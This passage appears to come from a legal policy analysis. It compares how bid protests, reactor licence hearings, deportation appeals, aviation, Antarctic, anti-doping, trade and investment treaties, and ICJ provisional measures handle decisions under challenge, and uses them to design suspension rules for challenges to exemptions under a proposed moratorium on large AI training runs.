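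Blue Origin lost twice, but protesters as a whole fare better. According to its annual report to Congress, the GAO received about 1,800 cases in fiscal year 2024 and upheld 16% of the protests it decided on the merits. The year before, it had upheld 31%, an unusually high share caused largely by many protests over a single health department procurement. In both years, the protester obtained some relief in about half of the cases, often because the agency corrected its decision without waiting for a ruling. Counting only the rulings therefore overstates how many protests are baseless.

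These figures are a better guide to a training moratorium than neighbours' lawsuits are, because the protester competes with the winner and gains from delaying the winner's work. The comparison is still imperfect, because losing bidders complain about unfair treatment, and most of the evidence on that is in the agency's own file, whereas a rival state would complain about what a model may become able to do.

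EU directives on public contracts reach a similar result by requiring a standstill of at least ten days between the award decision and the signing of larger contracts. If a losing bidder applies for review in that time, the authority may not sign until the review body has at least decided on interim measures. Pausing before the signing spares the authority and the winning bidder the disruption of stopping halfway through the work.

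### Changes to reactor licences

Congress chose a different solution for the American nuclear industry after a dispute in which the contested act was over before the court ruled. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left radioactive krypton gas in the damaged reactor's containment building. In June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the operator to release the gas into the air. The Atomic Energy Act entitles people to a hearing if a licence change may affect their interests, and Steven Sholly and others had asked for one. The NRC replied that the change involved "no significant hazards consideration" and put it into effect without a hearing. The operator finished releasing the gas in July. In November a federal appeals court ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the commission should have held the hearing first.

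If the ruling had stood, anyone could have delayed even a trivial licence change by asking for a hearing. Congress responded in January 1983 with the Sholly amendment, and the Supreme Court set the ruling aside. The NRC may now put a change to a reactor licence into effect while a request for a hearing is pending and hold the hearing later, provided it first finds that the change involves no significant hazards consideration.

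Under the NRC's regulations, the finding depends on whether the change would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC has already evaluated, make possible a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If it would do any of these, a requested hearing has to come first. The NRC normally publishes its proposed finding and gives the public 30 days to comment, with shorter procedures for emergencies such as an imminent shutdown.

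In their report on the final text, negotiators from both chambers of Congress told the NRC to take special care with changes that have irreversible consequences, such as permission to release more radiation, because acting before a hearing would in practice take away the right to one. The release of the krypton gas would have fallen under that warning. Courts can also review the finding. In 1986 a federal appeals court decided that the NRC had wrongly applied it to a plan to store spent fuel more densely at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and should have held the hearing first.

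The reactor rule would be hard to apply to the start of an exempted training run. Its first two questions compare a change with accidents that engineers have already analysed for that reactor, and nobody has a comparable list for a model that does not exist yet. An agency that let the run start because it found no significant hazard would be relying on the same forecast that the challenger disputes. The rule would suit changes to a run that the agency has already examined, such as replacing failed chips or training for 2% longer. If each of these required a full stop, a rival could easily obstruct the run.

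### Removals that a court cannot reverse

The European Court of Human Rights has developed the clearest principle on irreversible harm in cases about people facing removal from a country. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone with an arguable complaint that a state has violated the Convention. The Court had to decide whether a remedy can be effective if the state may deport the person before a judge rules.

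*Čonka v. Belgium* (2002) concerned a Slovak Roma family whom the Belgian authorities had detained and flown back to Slovakia. The family could have used an urgent procedure before Belgium's highest administrative court, but an application did not legally oblige the government to wait. Belgium argued that in practice its officials and judges took care that nobody was deported before a ruling. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because a practice can fail and officials were free to abandon it. It held that an effective remedy must be able to prevent measures that breach the Convention and have potentially irreversible effects.

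In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights went further and held that a remedy must automatically suspend removal when the person risks torture or inhuman treatment afterwards. An Eritrean asylum seeker at a Paris airport could ask a judge for urgent protection, and the judge normally ruled within 48 hours, but the application did not suspend his removal. France changed its law the same year. Asylum seekers refused entry at the border now had 48 hours to go to court, and the judge had 72 hours to decide. The police could not remove them in the meantime.

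In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), the Grand Chamber limited when suspension must be automatic. French police had deported a Brazilian man from French Guiana, where he had lived for years, less than an hour after he applied to a judge. A court later found the removal order unlawful. The Grand Chamber found a violation but held that complaints about family and private life do not require automatic suspension, only a real chance to have a judge examine the case before removal. Automatic suspension remained necessary where life or protection from torture was at stake. In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the court also narrowed the *Čonka* rule on collective expulsions by no longer requiring suspension if the people concerned did not claim such a risk.

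Part of this applies to training runs. A developer's promise to wait, or an agency's habit of asking it to wait, would be open to the same objection as the Belgian practice. A fast procedure would also be inadequate if the developer could legally finish the run before the challenge is decided. The court requires stronger protection where the potential harm is greater, which suggests automatic suspension only for runs whose worst plausible consequences are grave and permanent, and a guaranteed early hearing for the rest.

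Deportation cases differ considerably from a challenge to a training run, however. The Convention protects an individual from a state when that individual faces a specific danger on arrival. The challenger of a training run would be a government that fears a less certain harm to many people. A deportation may be complete when the plane lands, whereas a finished model in a locked data centre may never harm anyone. Delaying a deportation for a few days also costs a government far less than a stay can cost the developer of a large run. The human rights cases therefore support suspension less strongly than they first appear to, unless the challenger can make an arguable case that the particular run is dangerous.

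The French solution is easier to apply to training runs than the principle. If a challenger had 48 hours to file and a judge had 72 hours to make a first decision, the run would wait at most five days. At the assumed price, the delay would cost at most $3 million for Run A and $30 million for Run B, or about 3% of Run B's computing cost.

### What explains the choice

Three considerations account for most of these rules, and they do not always point the same way. The table compares the losses at stake.

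| Contested decision | Does a challenge suspend it? | Who loses if it waits | Who loses if it wrongly takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax demand (Germany) | No | The treasury | The taxpayer, who can get a refund |
| Building permit (Germany, France) | No, but a judge can stop the work | The owner | The neighbour, who may have to live with the building |
| Demand for safety data (REACH) | Yes | The public, if the substance is dangerous | The company, which has paid for the study |
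| Withdrawal of an aviation certificate (EU) | No | Passengers | The airline or manufacturer |
| Federal contract (US) | Yes, for up to 100 days, unless the agency overrides | The agency and the winner | The losing bidder |
| Reactor licence change (US) | Only if it involves significant hazards | The operator | People near the plant |
| Removal to a country where the person risks torture | Yes | The state | The person removed |

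Legislators are reluctant to let one private party halt another's project. In German law, a challenge suspends a decision by default because the typical case is a citizen resisting a state order, and the state can usually wait. When a neighbour contests a permit, the delay harms the owner, so the legislature removed automatic suspension for such challenges. An applicant for a training exemption is in the owner's position, which is an argument against automatic suspension.

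The case for suspension is weaker, however, when the harm can be reversed. A wrongly collected tax can be refunded, but nothing repairs a wrongful deportation to a country that tortures. Between these extremes, judges look at the particular project, as they did with the two kinds of forest. In American contract law, a loss that is reversible in theory can still justify a stop. An agency could always cancel a contract and start again, but few would think this sensible once the winner has done most of the work. Likewise, few would think it sensible to delete an expensive model after training it, even if nobody had stolen a copy.

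Automatic suspension is tolerable only if weak challenges are few or end quickly. Almost every taxpayer would file an objection if doing so postponed the bill. Germany ends suspension some months after a first defeat in court. In Austria, suspension is no longer automatic at the highest level, where most of the remaining challenges have already failed once. Congress accepted that most of the bid protests decided by the GAO would fail, but limited each suspension to 100 days. Nobody knows how many challenges to training exemptions would be weak. Rival states would have more reason than losing bidders to file weak challenges, since a delay could serve their security as well as their industry.

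For a run far above the cap, the combination favours an automatic stop that ends within days unless a judge extends it. A run close to the cap that would produce a model like those already in circulation is more like the building permit, provided that someone can reach a judge within the six days.

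## Whether a challenge suspends a decision under existing treaties

A neighbour who challenges a decision in Germany or France can usually get before a judge within days or weeks, so a poor default rule on suspension does limited damage. Few treaties provide such quick access to a judge, and their default rule often applies until the final ruling, which may take years. Five international texts have a written rule for that period, covering civil aviation, the Antarctic environment, doping in sport, world trade and disputes between investors and states. Only the anti-doping rules deal with exemptions from a ban, but disputes under the others have been longer and more bitter.

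### Civil aviation

Article 86 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, sets opposite defaults for two kinds of decision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, applies the convention through a Council of 36 states. A Council decision on whether an airline complies with the convention stays in effect during an appeal unless the Council decides otherwise, according to the text reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. All other Council decisions "shall, if appealed from, be suspended until the appeal is decided", as quoted in ICAO's *Supplement to the 2024 Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly*.

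The airline rule resembles the EU's rule on aviation certificates, and no well-known case seems to have been decided by it. The second rule mostly concerns disputes between states, where the record goes back more than fifty years.

In early 1971, India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and set fire to it. The closure cut the direct route between West and East Pakistan, and Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. India objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection in July, and India appealed to the International Court of Justice in August. Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspended the Council's decision until the court dismissed the appeal on 18 August 1972, almost a year later. The Council never ruled on the complaint itself, because the two countries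 settled and ended the case in 1976.

Qatar's case took longer. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar brought its case to the Council in October. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), the Council rejected the four states' objections on 29 June 2018, and they appealed five days later. The court dismissed the appeal after 741 days. ICAO's *Settlement of differences* records that the four states filed their defence on the substance three weeks after the judgment, and that the Council then postponed the matter to its next session. The parties reconciled in January 2021, but Qatar's cases against Bahrain and the Emirates were still formally pending in mid-2025.

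In both disputes, Article 86 suspended the Council's decision but not the contested conduct, so the airspace stayed closed throughout, to the benefit of the states that had closed it. The same clause could therefore stop a training run or protect it, depending on which side appeals. If the Council grants an exemption and the rival appeals, the appeal suspends the exemption and the run has to stop. If the Council upholds a complaint against a run and the developer's government appeals, the appeal suspends the order to stop.

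Two appeals now before the court show how little a state has to do to suspend a decision by appealing. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached the convention when Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and told the parties to start negotiating reparation immediately. *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) describes this as the Council's first decision on the merits. Russia appealed, and ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* lists the decision as suspended from 18 September 2025 until the court rules. Russia did not have to show that its appeal had any prospect of success or that waiting would do less harm than complying.

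The other appeal concerns Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which Iran's military shot down in January 2020. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran before the Council, which rejected Iran's preliminary objections on 17 March 2025. Iran appealed on 17 April, and the campaign site PS752 Justice reports that the Council's proceedings have been paused since. The four states filed their written answer to the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada (2026). That was 344 days after Iran filed, long enough to complete Run B twice. The court has also set and then extended the deadlines for a second round of written arguments (ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*).

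The court has decided three appeals, India's and two parallel ones in the Qatar dispute, and all three failed. India still gained almost a year by appealing, and the four states in the Qatar dispute gained two years, though three appeals are a small sample and the states may have had reasonable legal grounds.

The way the Council decides disputes is an argument for the aviation rule. Iran complains in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025) that each side had 30 minutes to speak, and that the Council then voted by secret ballot without asking questions or deliberating. The vote was 21 to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran also complains that the reasons it received in April differed from those on which the Council had voted. This is the losing party's account, but Foysal also notes that the Council's earlier decisions on objections gave no reasons, and that the court asked for them in 2020.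 A state has a fair claim to wait for a court if diplomats made the first decision. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would be a similar body, but the draft lacks the rule in Article 84 of the aviation convention that bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party.

Article 86 also does not suspend a decision until a state appeals, and a state has sixty days after receiving the decision to do so. If a training treaty copied this rule, a rival could wait until day 59 to challenge an exemption. By then, Run A would have been over for more than seven weeks and Run B would be 40% complete. The developer of Run B would have to stop without warning until the court ruled.

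### Antarctica

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) puts the waiting period before a state decides whether to go ahead with an activity. The state must first assess the environmental effects of what it plans to do, such as building a research station. If the activity is likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact, the state must write a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation and send a draft to all the other parties, which have 90 days to comment. An expert committee examines the draft and advises the treaty parties' regular meeting.

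The state may not decide to go ahead until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft. But Annex I, printed with *The Antarctic Treaty* in a Japanese government collection, limits this delay to 15 months from the day the state circulated the draft. The state must also circulate a final evaluation that addresses the comments at least 60 days before work begins. National law can make these duties conditions for a permit. Under the United Kingdom's *The Antarctic Regulations 1995* (1995), an applicant preparing the final evaluation must consider other states' comments, the committee's advice and the meeting's discussion.

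No other state can forbid the project. The best-known test of this was Russia's plan to drill into Lake Vostok, which lies under almost four kilometres of ice and had been sealed off for perhaps millions of years. Scientists feared that the kerosene in the borehole would contaminate the lake. Russia circulated a draft evaluation in the early 2000s, and other parties found gaps in it. The 15 months ended long before Russia produced its final evaluation, and its drillers reached the lake in February 2012. The criticism may have made Russia more careful, but drill problems also delayed the project for years, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed.

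Entering a sealed Antarctic lake for the first time is about as irreversible as finishing a set of weights, yet the parties to the Antarctic environmental protocol chose a delay over a veto. They could accept a long delay. They meet roughly once a year, so a limit of 15 months ensures that every draft environmental evaluation reaches at least one meeting. The same limit in a treaty on AI training would outlast almost any run. An agency can convene its members by video, so the structure would work just as well with a limit of a few weeks.

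The Antarctic rule has two other features worth copying. It applies only above a threshold of expected impact, so a treaty could similarly reserve the wait for training runs far above the cap. It also covers every project above the threshold, whether or not anyone objects, so a developer would know about the delay when booking its chips. The fixed limit on the wait protects the developer from a rival that keeps asking for more time.

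### Exemptions from the ban on doping

The World Anti-Doping Code, published by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), bans athletes from using certain substances but allows exemptions for those who need them as medicine. The Code is not itself a treaty. Sports bodies and anti-doping organisations sign it, and governments support it through a separate UNESCO convention. The current edition dates from 2021, and World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* reports that its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* shows both versions of the article on medical exemptions, and the rules described here are the same in both, apart from wording.

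Suppose a runner with a national exemption for a banned medicine qualifies for international races. Her international federation must recognise the exemption if it meets WADA's criteria. If the federation refuses, she or her national agency has 21 days to ask WADA for a review. Until WADA decides, the exemption remains valid for national competitions and out-of-competition tests, but not for international competitions.

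The same thing happens in reverse. If the federation grants the exemption and the runner's national agency objects, the agency has 21 days to refer the matter to WADA. In the meantime, the exemption is valid for international races but not for national ones. If the agency doesn't refer the matter in time, the exemption takes effect at national level when the 21 days are over. An exemption under review is therefore valid only in races governed by the body that granted it.

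This compromise is possible because competitions can be treated separately, whereas the effects of a training run are much harder to divide by country. Weights produced in one country are just as easy to steal when another country refuses to recognise the exemption. A treaty could instead divide the use of the model. If a rival state challenged the medical model, the developer could train and test it at home while hospitals in the challenging state, and in any state that joined the challenge, waited for the ruling. That would suit a dispute about whether the model gives safe medical advice, but it would do almost nothing for a state that fears the model's existence.

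If an anti-doping body fails to decide on a proper application for an exemption within a reasonable time, the Code counts this as a refusal, which the athlete can appeal. The MIRI draft instead treats silence as approval. The Code's rule is safer where the ban matters more than the exemption, though "a reasonable time" is too vague for an applicant to know when a delay becomes a refusal.

Article 13.1 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) sets the general rule that anti-doping decisions "shall remain in effect while under appeal unless the appellate body orders otherwise". The 2021 edition has the same rule. For international athletes, the appellate body is the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Parties other than WADA have 21 days to appeal after receiving the decision or, if they request the complete file in time, after receiving the file.

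The case of the figure skater Kamila Valieva shows how the rule works under great time pressure. During the Winter Olympics in February 2022, Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her because of a positive test for a banned heart drug, and lifted the suspension a day later. The International Olympic Committee, WADA and the skating federation appealed, but their appeals did not reinstate the suspension, and on 14 February the court's panel refused to reimpose it. She competed the next day. Almost two years later the court banned her for four years, and the Russian team lost its gold medal in the team event. The American skaters received the gold medals in Paris in August 2024.

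In that case the sporting authorities eventually corrected the result, although the Americans never had their ceremony in Beijing. The authorities could correct it because a medal is a title that an organisation can award and take back. If a tribunal let a training run finish and later found the exemption unlawful, it could also withdraw the developer's permission, but the trained model would still exist.

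The Code also limits who may appeal. Under a comment in the 2027 edition, athletes who might benefit from a competitor's disqualification have no right to appeal, and neither do their national federations. WADA, the international federation and the national agency can appeal. A similar rule in a training treaty would keep out rival developers, who have an interest in delay. It could not keep out rival states, because the state that would gain most from delaying a foreign model may also be the one the model endangers. But a treaty could let its own technical staff challenge an exemption, so that a well-founded objection would not depend on a competitor to bring it.

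### World trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the clearest example of the risk of letting an appeal suspend a decision. When one member complains about another's trade measures, a panel of experts hears the case and writes a report. The report binds the parties only after the members collectively adopt it, which they must do within 60 days unless a party appeals or they all agree not to. If a party appeals, the members can't adopt the report until the appeal is over. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, is supposed to finish within 60 days, or 90 at most.

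This worked tolerably well for more than twenty years. The United States objected to several of the Appellate Body's practices, including its disregard for the 90-day deadline, according to a summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI. Since 2017 the United States has blocked every new appointment, which it can do alone because appointments need consensus. The terms of two of the last three judges ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case.

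An appeal still blocks adoption of a panel's report, so a member that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that does not exist, and the report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* observes that losing members could have let the reports be adopted but have generally appealed instead.

The WTO's *Panel reports subject to pending appeals* (2023) lists the reports whose appeals were unresolved at the end of 2022. There were roughly two dozen, judging by the chapter's 26 pages in a book that gives each dispute one page. The number has grown since. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act that favour American-made components, and the United States appealed (Naidu (2026), *Into the Void*). The appeal lets the United States avoid the ruling because the Appellate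 Body has no members to hear it. On 24 February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 members to fill the vacancies (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

Some members have found ways around the problem. A group that does not include the United States has agreed to send its appeals to arbitration. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) reviews the disputes of 2020 to 2022 and finds that some parties used arbitration and others gave up their right to appeal. All of these solutions require the losing party's consent.

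In a training treaty, suspension without a time limit would likewise work as a veto. If a challenge under the MIRI draft suspended the exemption until the Executive Council ruled, any state could stop any run by filing a complaint and keeping the Council from reaching a decision. Even small states would then have a veto, which the draft denies to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

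A deadline for the ruling does not stop a suspension from continuing indefinitely. The WTO's deadline for appeal rulings became useless once its Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. To prevent that, the suspension itself has to end on a fixed date, as the Antarctic delay does after 15 months, even if no ruling has come. But an automatic end gives the applicant's government a reason to object to judges, or refuse to appoint its own, until the date has passed and the run can begin without review. Rules on appointments therefore matter as much as the time limit. They could keep judges in office until their successors arrive and let an outside authority fill a vacant seat within days.

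### Investment arbitration

A fifth rule comes from the 1965 convention that set up the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group. ICSID tribunals decide claims by foreign investors against states. The losing side cannot appeal, but it can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award on a few narrow grounds, such as that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers. If that request includes one for a stay of enforcement, Article 52 provides that "enforcement shall be stayed provisionally until the Committee rules on such request". The committee can then end the stay or continue it until it decides on the annulment.

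The convention thus gives the losing side an automatic stay, and a committee later decides whether it was justified. A similar automatic stop would suit a training run far above the cap. But the ICSID stay lasts until the committee rules on it, and the 30 days the centre's rules allow for that ruling begin only once the committee has been formed.

A case against Argentina illustrates the weakness. In 2007 a tribunal ordered Argentina to pay the American energy company Sempra $128 million over measures it had taken during its financial crisis. Argentina applied for annulment and a stay in early 2008, so Sempra could not enforce the award. The committee did not rule on the stay until March 2009, when it offered to continue the stay if Argentina paid $75 million into an escrow account. Argentina did not pay, and in August the committee lifted the stay. In June 2010 it annulled the award.

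Argentina was therefore protected for the first year, before anyone had examined its arguments, but not for the last ten months, although those arguments turned out to be right. The committee's 2009 decision may still have been reasonable, because it had not yet heard the whole case and its condition tested whether Argentina would back its request with money. Interest could compensate Sempra for a delayed payment, but a developer with 100,000 idle chips could not wait a year for a provisional ruling, so a training treaty would need judges already in office when a challenge arrives.

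Requiring a deposit could also discourage weak challenges. A state that wanted to stop Run B for 28 days might have to deposit part of the $168 million the delay might cost, and would lose it if the tribunal found the challenge abusive. The deposit would have to depend on the challenger's means, because poor states could not otherwise afford it, and they may have the most to fear from a model they had no part in building.

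### The rules compared

Only the Antarctic rule ends the wait automatically on a fixed date. Where the table gives no limit, a state could still ask an international court for provisional measures if a treaty gave the court jurisdiction.

| Contested decision | Position during the challenge | Time limit | Who can change the position earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Council: whether an airline complies | The decision stays in effect | None | The Council |
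| ICAO Council: any other matter | An appeal suspends the decision | None; 354 and 741 days in the appeals decided in 1972 and 2020 | Nobody, unless the appellant withdraws |
| Antarctica: a project with more than a minor or transitory impact | The state may not yet decide to go ahead | 15 months from circulation of the draft | The treaty meeting, by considering the draft sooner |
| Anti-doping: a medical exemption under review by WADA | Valid at the level that granted it, not at the level that disputes it | 21 days to ask for a review, none fixed for the review | WADA, by deciding |
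| Anti-doping: other decisions under appeal | The decision stays in effect | 21 days to appeal for parties other than WADA | The appellate body |
| WTO: a panel report | An appeal blocks adoption | 90 days on paper, none in practice since December 2019 | The party that appealed, by withdrawing |
| ICSID: an arbitral award | A request suspends enforcement | 30 days for the committee to rule on the stay, once it exists | The committee, which can attach conditions |

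## When the International Court of Justice orders a state to stop

If a moratorium treaty had no rule on pending challenges, an objecting state could still ask the International Court of Justice to stop the run, provided the treaty gave the court jurisdiction. Article 41 of the court's Statute lets it indicate provisional measures "to preserve the respective rights of either party" until it gives judgment. The objecting state has to request these measures in addition to filing its case, and satisfy five conditions. The other state may continue the run until the court rules on the request.

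In two cases about projects under construction, a Danish bridge and two pulp mills in Uruguay, the court took 67 and 70 days to refuse requests to stop the work. After 70 days Run B would be almost half complete. While a request is pending, the court's rules allow its president to call on the parties to act so that any later order can still have effect. A cooperative government might then hold the run back, but the call is not an order.

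### The five conditions

The court can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, either in a general declaration or in a treaty clause. According to the International Court of Justice's *Passage through the Great Belt* (1991), the order in the bridge case, the judges can indicate measures before they finally settle whether they have jurisdiction, as long as the texts that the complaining state relies on seem to give it to them.

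Some cases fail even this light test. In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide and asked for provisional measures. In May the court refused the request and removed the case from its list, because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that excluded the court's jurisdiction. A state that joined a moratorium with a similar reservation would also be safe from an order to stop a run, so a drafter who wants the court to have this power should forbid such reservations.

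The rights the complaining state wants to protect must be plausible. In 1991 Denmark argued that Finland had to show a reasonable prospect of winning, but the court did not go that far. Denmark accepted that Finnish ships had a right of passage and disputed only its extent, and the judges held that provisional measures can protect a disputed right of this kind. Since 2009 the court has asked whether the claimed rights are at least plausible, which requires much less than proof.

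A finding of plausibility is easy to misread. In January 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, the court found it plausible that Palestinians had the right at stake, which was protection from genocide. TRT World's *What to know about the ICJ's historic ruling about Israel's conduct* (2024) reported this finding but also wrote that the charge of genocide was plausible, a stronger claim. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later corrected that reading in an interview. In a training dispute, the judges could likewise find it plausible that a state has a right to see the moratorium observed without taking a view on whether the exemption was lawful.

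The measure requested must also be linked to the right claimed. In the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2006), Argentina argued that building work on the Uruguayan side was already driving away investment in tourism and property. The Court replied that Argentina had not shown that stopping the work would reverse those losses. A request to stop Run B would be obviously linked to the right to see the ban observed, but a request that the developer hand its training methods to the rival state would not.

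The last two conditions are that a disputed right faces irreparable prejudice and that the matter is urgent, meaning the prejudice may happen before the judgment. In its recent orders the court has required a "real and imminent" risk.

A state that satisfies all five may still get less than it asked for. TRT World reported that in January 2024 the court told Israel to do more to protect civilians in Gaza and to report back within a month, but did not order a ceasefire. A month into Run B, the developer would have done about a fifth of the training.

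### The bridge over the Great Belt

Denmark planned a bridge with 65 metres of clearance over the Great Belt, one of the straits between the Baltic and the open sea. Some of the drill ships and oil rigs built in Finnish shipyards were too tall to pass under it. In May 1991 Finland asked the court to stop, until the judgment, any construction that would block its ships.

The court unanimously refused the request because it was not urgent. Denmark had assured the judges that nothing would obstruct the strait before the end of 1994, when work on the bridge's cables would begin, and the court expected to give judgment before then. According to *Finland Brings a Case Against Denmark*, the court set deadlines the same day of 30 December 1991 for Finland's main written argument and 1 June 1992 for Denmark's. It also promised to decide the case with all possible speed. A fast judgment can replace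 a stop order if the project is slow enough, as the bridge was, but a training run usually moves too quickly for this.

The order favours challengers on one point. Denmark argued that the Finnish yards could send most of their rigs through another strait, or leave part of the tower off until the rig had passed the bridge. The judges would not assume at that early stage that a detour excused interfering with the right Finland claimed. By the same reasoning, a state seeking to stop Run B would not have to prove that it lacked other protection against the model, such as inspections of the data centre.

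Finland's best argument was that Denmark would make the result irreversible long before the cables went up. The contractors' offers for the bridge expired on 18 August 1991, and every contract and finished section would make the project harder to redesign. The developer of a large training run makes similar early commitments when it signs for chips and power a year in advance. The judges were not persuaded, replying that nothing a state does while a case is pending can improve its legal position, and that Denmark, knowing what Finland claimed, had to decide for itself whether to delay or modify the bridge.

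Denmark had also asked that Finland undertake to pay for all of Denmark's losses if the court ordered a halt and Finland's claim later failed. Because the court refused to order a halt, it never ruled on this request.

Finland dropped the case in 1992 under a settlement in which Denmark reportedly paid it 90 million kroner. The bridge opened in 1998 with the clearance that Denmark had planned. Finland's interest in the strait was largely commercial, so money was a reasonable remedy, but it would be a poor one for a government that objects to a model because it fears what the model could do.

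### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay authorised a Spanish company, ENCE, and a Finnish one, Botnia, to build pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to notify and consult the other before building anything that might affect the river. Argentina argued that Uruguay had skipped these steps and that the mills would pollute the water. In May 2006 Argentina asked the court to suspend the permits and the building work.

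Uruguay's main reply was that building a mill does not pollute a river. Pollution could begin only when the mills started operating, in August 2007 and June 2008, and they needed further permits before then. Uruguay also argued that a suspension would cost the companies so much that both projects might collapse. It valued the mills at 2% of its gross domestic product and claimed that halting them would itself cause irreparable prejudice to its right to develop its own territory.

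The court refused the suspension by fourteen votes to one. Argentina had presented no evidence that construction would do irreparable damage, and pollution was more than a year away. The judges said Argentina could make a new request if the facts changed.

Argentina also claimed that a challenge under the 1975 treaty had suspensive effect, meaning that a disputed project could not be built until the court had ruled. The judges declined to decide whether this was right, because they were not convinced that a later judgment would be unable to remedy a breach. This should worry anyone drafting a moratorium, because a state that relied on a similar clause to stop a training run might get the same answer. The model might then exist before the state learned whether the clause had required the developer to wait.

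The judgment came in April 2010, almost four years after the request, when Botnia's mill had been operating for more than two years. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, and that it should not have authorised the mills before negotiations with Argentina were over. But it rejected Argentina's view that the treaty also barred Uruguay from building after the negotiations had failed, while the court considered the case. Uruguay was free to build during that time, at its own risk. If the drafters of a moratorium want a training run to stop during a challenge, they have to state explicitly that it may not start or continue until the reviewing body has ruled.

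### What it costs to proceed at one's own risk

In its 2006 order, the International Court of Justice warned that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of a later finding against it. The court repeated what it had told Denmark, that it could still order a state to modify or dismantle unlawful works. On this view, others would not have to accept the mills just because they had already been built.

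The court let Uruguay's mill stand. It held in 2010 that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina, and that dismantling the mill would not be an appropriate remedy for a failure to notify and consult. The judges had found no proof that the mill was polluting the river beyond the permitted limits. Denmark paid something, but only because it chose to settle. Tesla was in a stricter position at Grünheide because it had promised in advance to restore the site.

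A developer that trains during a challenge would run a somewhat greater risk than Uruguay did. If the court found the exemption invalid, the breach would concern the model's existence as well as the steps that came before it. Deleting a model is also physically much easier than demolishing a factory. But international law does not require a state to undo its act if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The owner of weights that cost $877 million to compute would certainly make that argument, especially if the model had turned out harmless.

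The rule also leaves the challenger exposed. "At its own risk" means that the developer cannot complain if it has to give up the weights. But if somebody steals them before the judgment, the challenger and many other states face the danger, and an order against the developer no longer protects them. The rule works tolerably well for a mill because the harm and the remedy are in the same place.

### Nuclear tests and a seismic survey

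Australia and New Zealand obtained the kind of order that Argentina did not. In May 1973 they asked the court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. In June, by eight votes to six, the court indicated that France should avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on their territory. The judges did not find that the fallout would do harm, but thought it enough that the scientific information did not rule out damage that might be irreparable. This is the most helpful precedent for a state that fears a model whose abilities nobody can predict, though it predates the court's current wording on real and imminent risk.

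France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part in the proceedings. It held another series of tests in July 1973, then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and tested again in the summer of 1974. In December 1974 the court closed the cases as moot, without deciding whether the tests had been lawful, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. By then the fallout from both series had spread.

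The *Aegean Sea* case of 1976 is less helpful to a challenger. A Turkish research ship was setting off small explosions to map the seabed in an area that Greece also claimed. Greece argued that the right to explore its seabed included the exclusive right to information about it, and that nobody could restore this exclusivity once Turkey had the data. The court refused to stop the survey because the ship was not damaging the seabed, building on it or taking oil, and because a later judgment could provide suitable reparation if Turkey had no right to the information. In 1978 the court found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

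This precedent would count against a challenger who argued that a training run gives engineers knowledge that no court can take back. The challenger could answer that Greece stood to lose a bargaining advantage over oil, which money can replace, whereas knowledge of how to build a dangerous model threatens people outside the dispute. That answer would not carry much weight unless the judges accepted that the model is dangerous.

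### Whether the orders bind

For most of the court's history, lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey provisional measures. Article 41 of its statute says the court may "indicate" such measures, which sounds like advice. The disagreement mattered most in the case of Walter LaGrand, a German national on death row in Arizona whom the American authorities had not told of his right to contact the German consulate. Germany went to the court on 2 March 1999. The next day, without holding a hearing, the judges indicated that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. The State Department passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and a senior government lawyer told the US Supreme Court that the order was not binding. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day.

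In 2001 the court held that its provisional measures are binding. In *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, Tomka and Hernández trace one of its reasons to a 1939 statement by the court's predecessor that parties must not do anything that could prejudice carrying out the eventual decision. They also report a suggestion that the law of the sea tribunal, whose founding treaty expressly makes its orders binding, may have prompted the older court to settle the question. Tomka was the court's vice-president when they wrote the paper.

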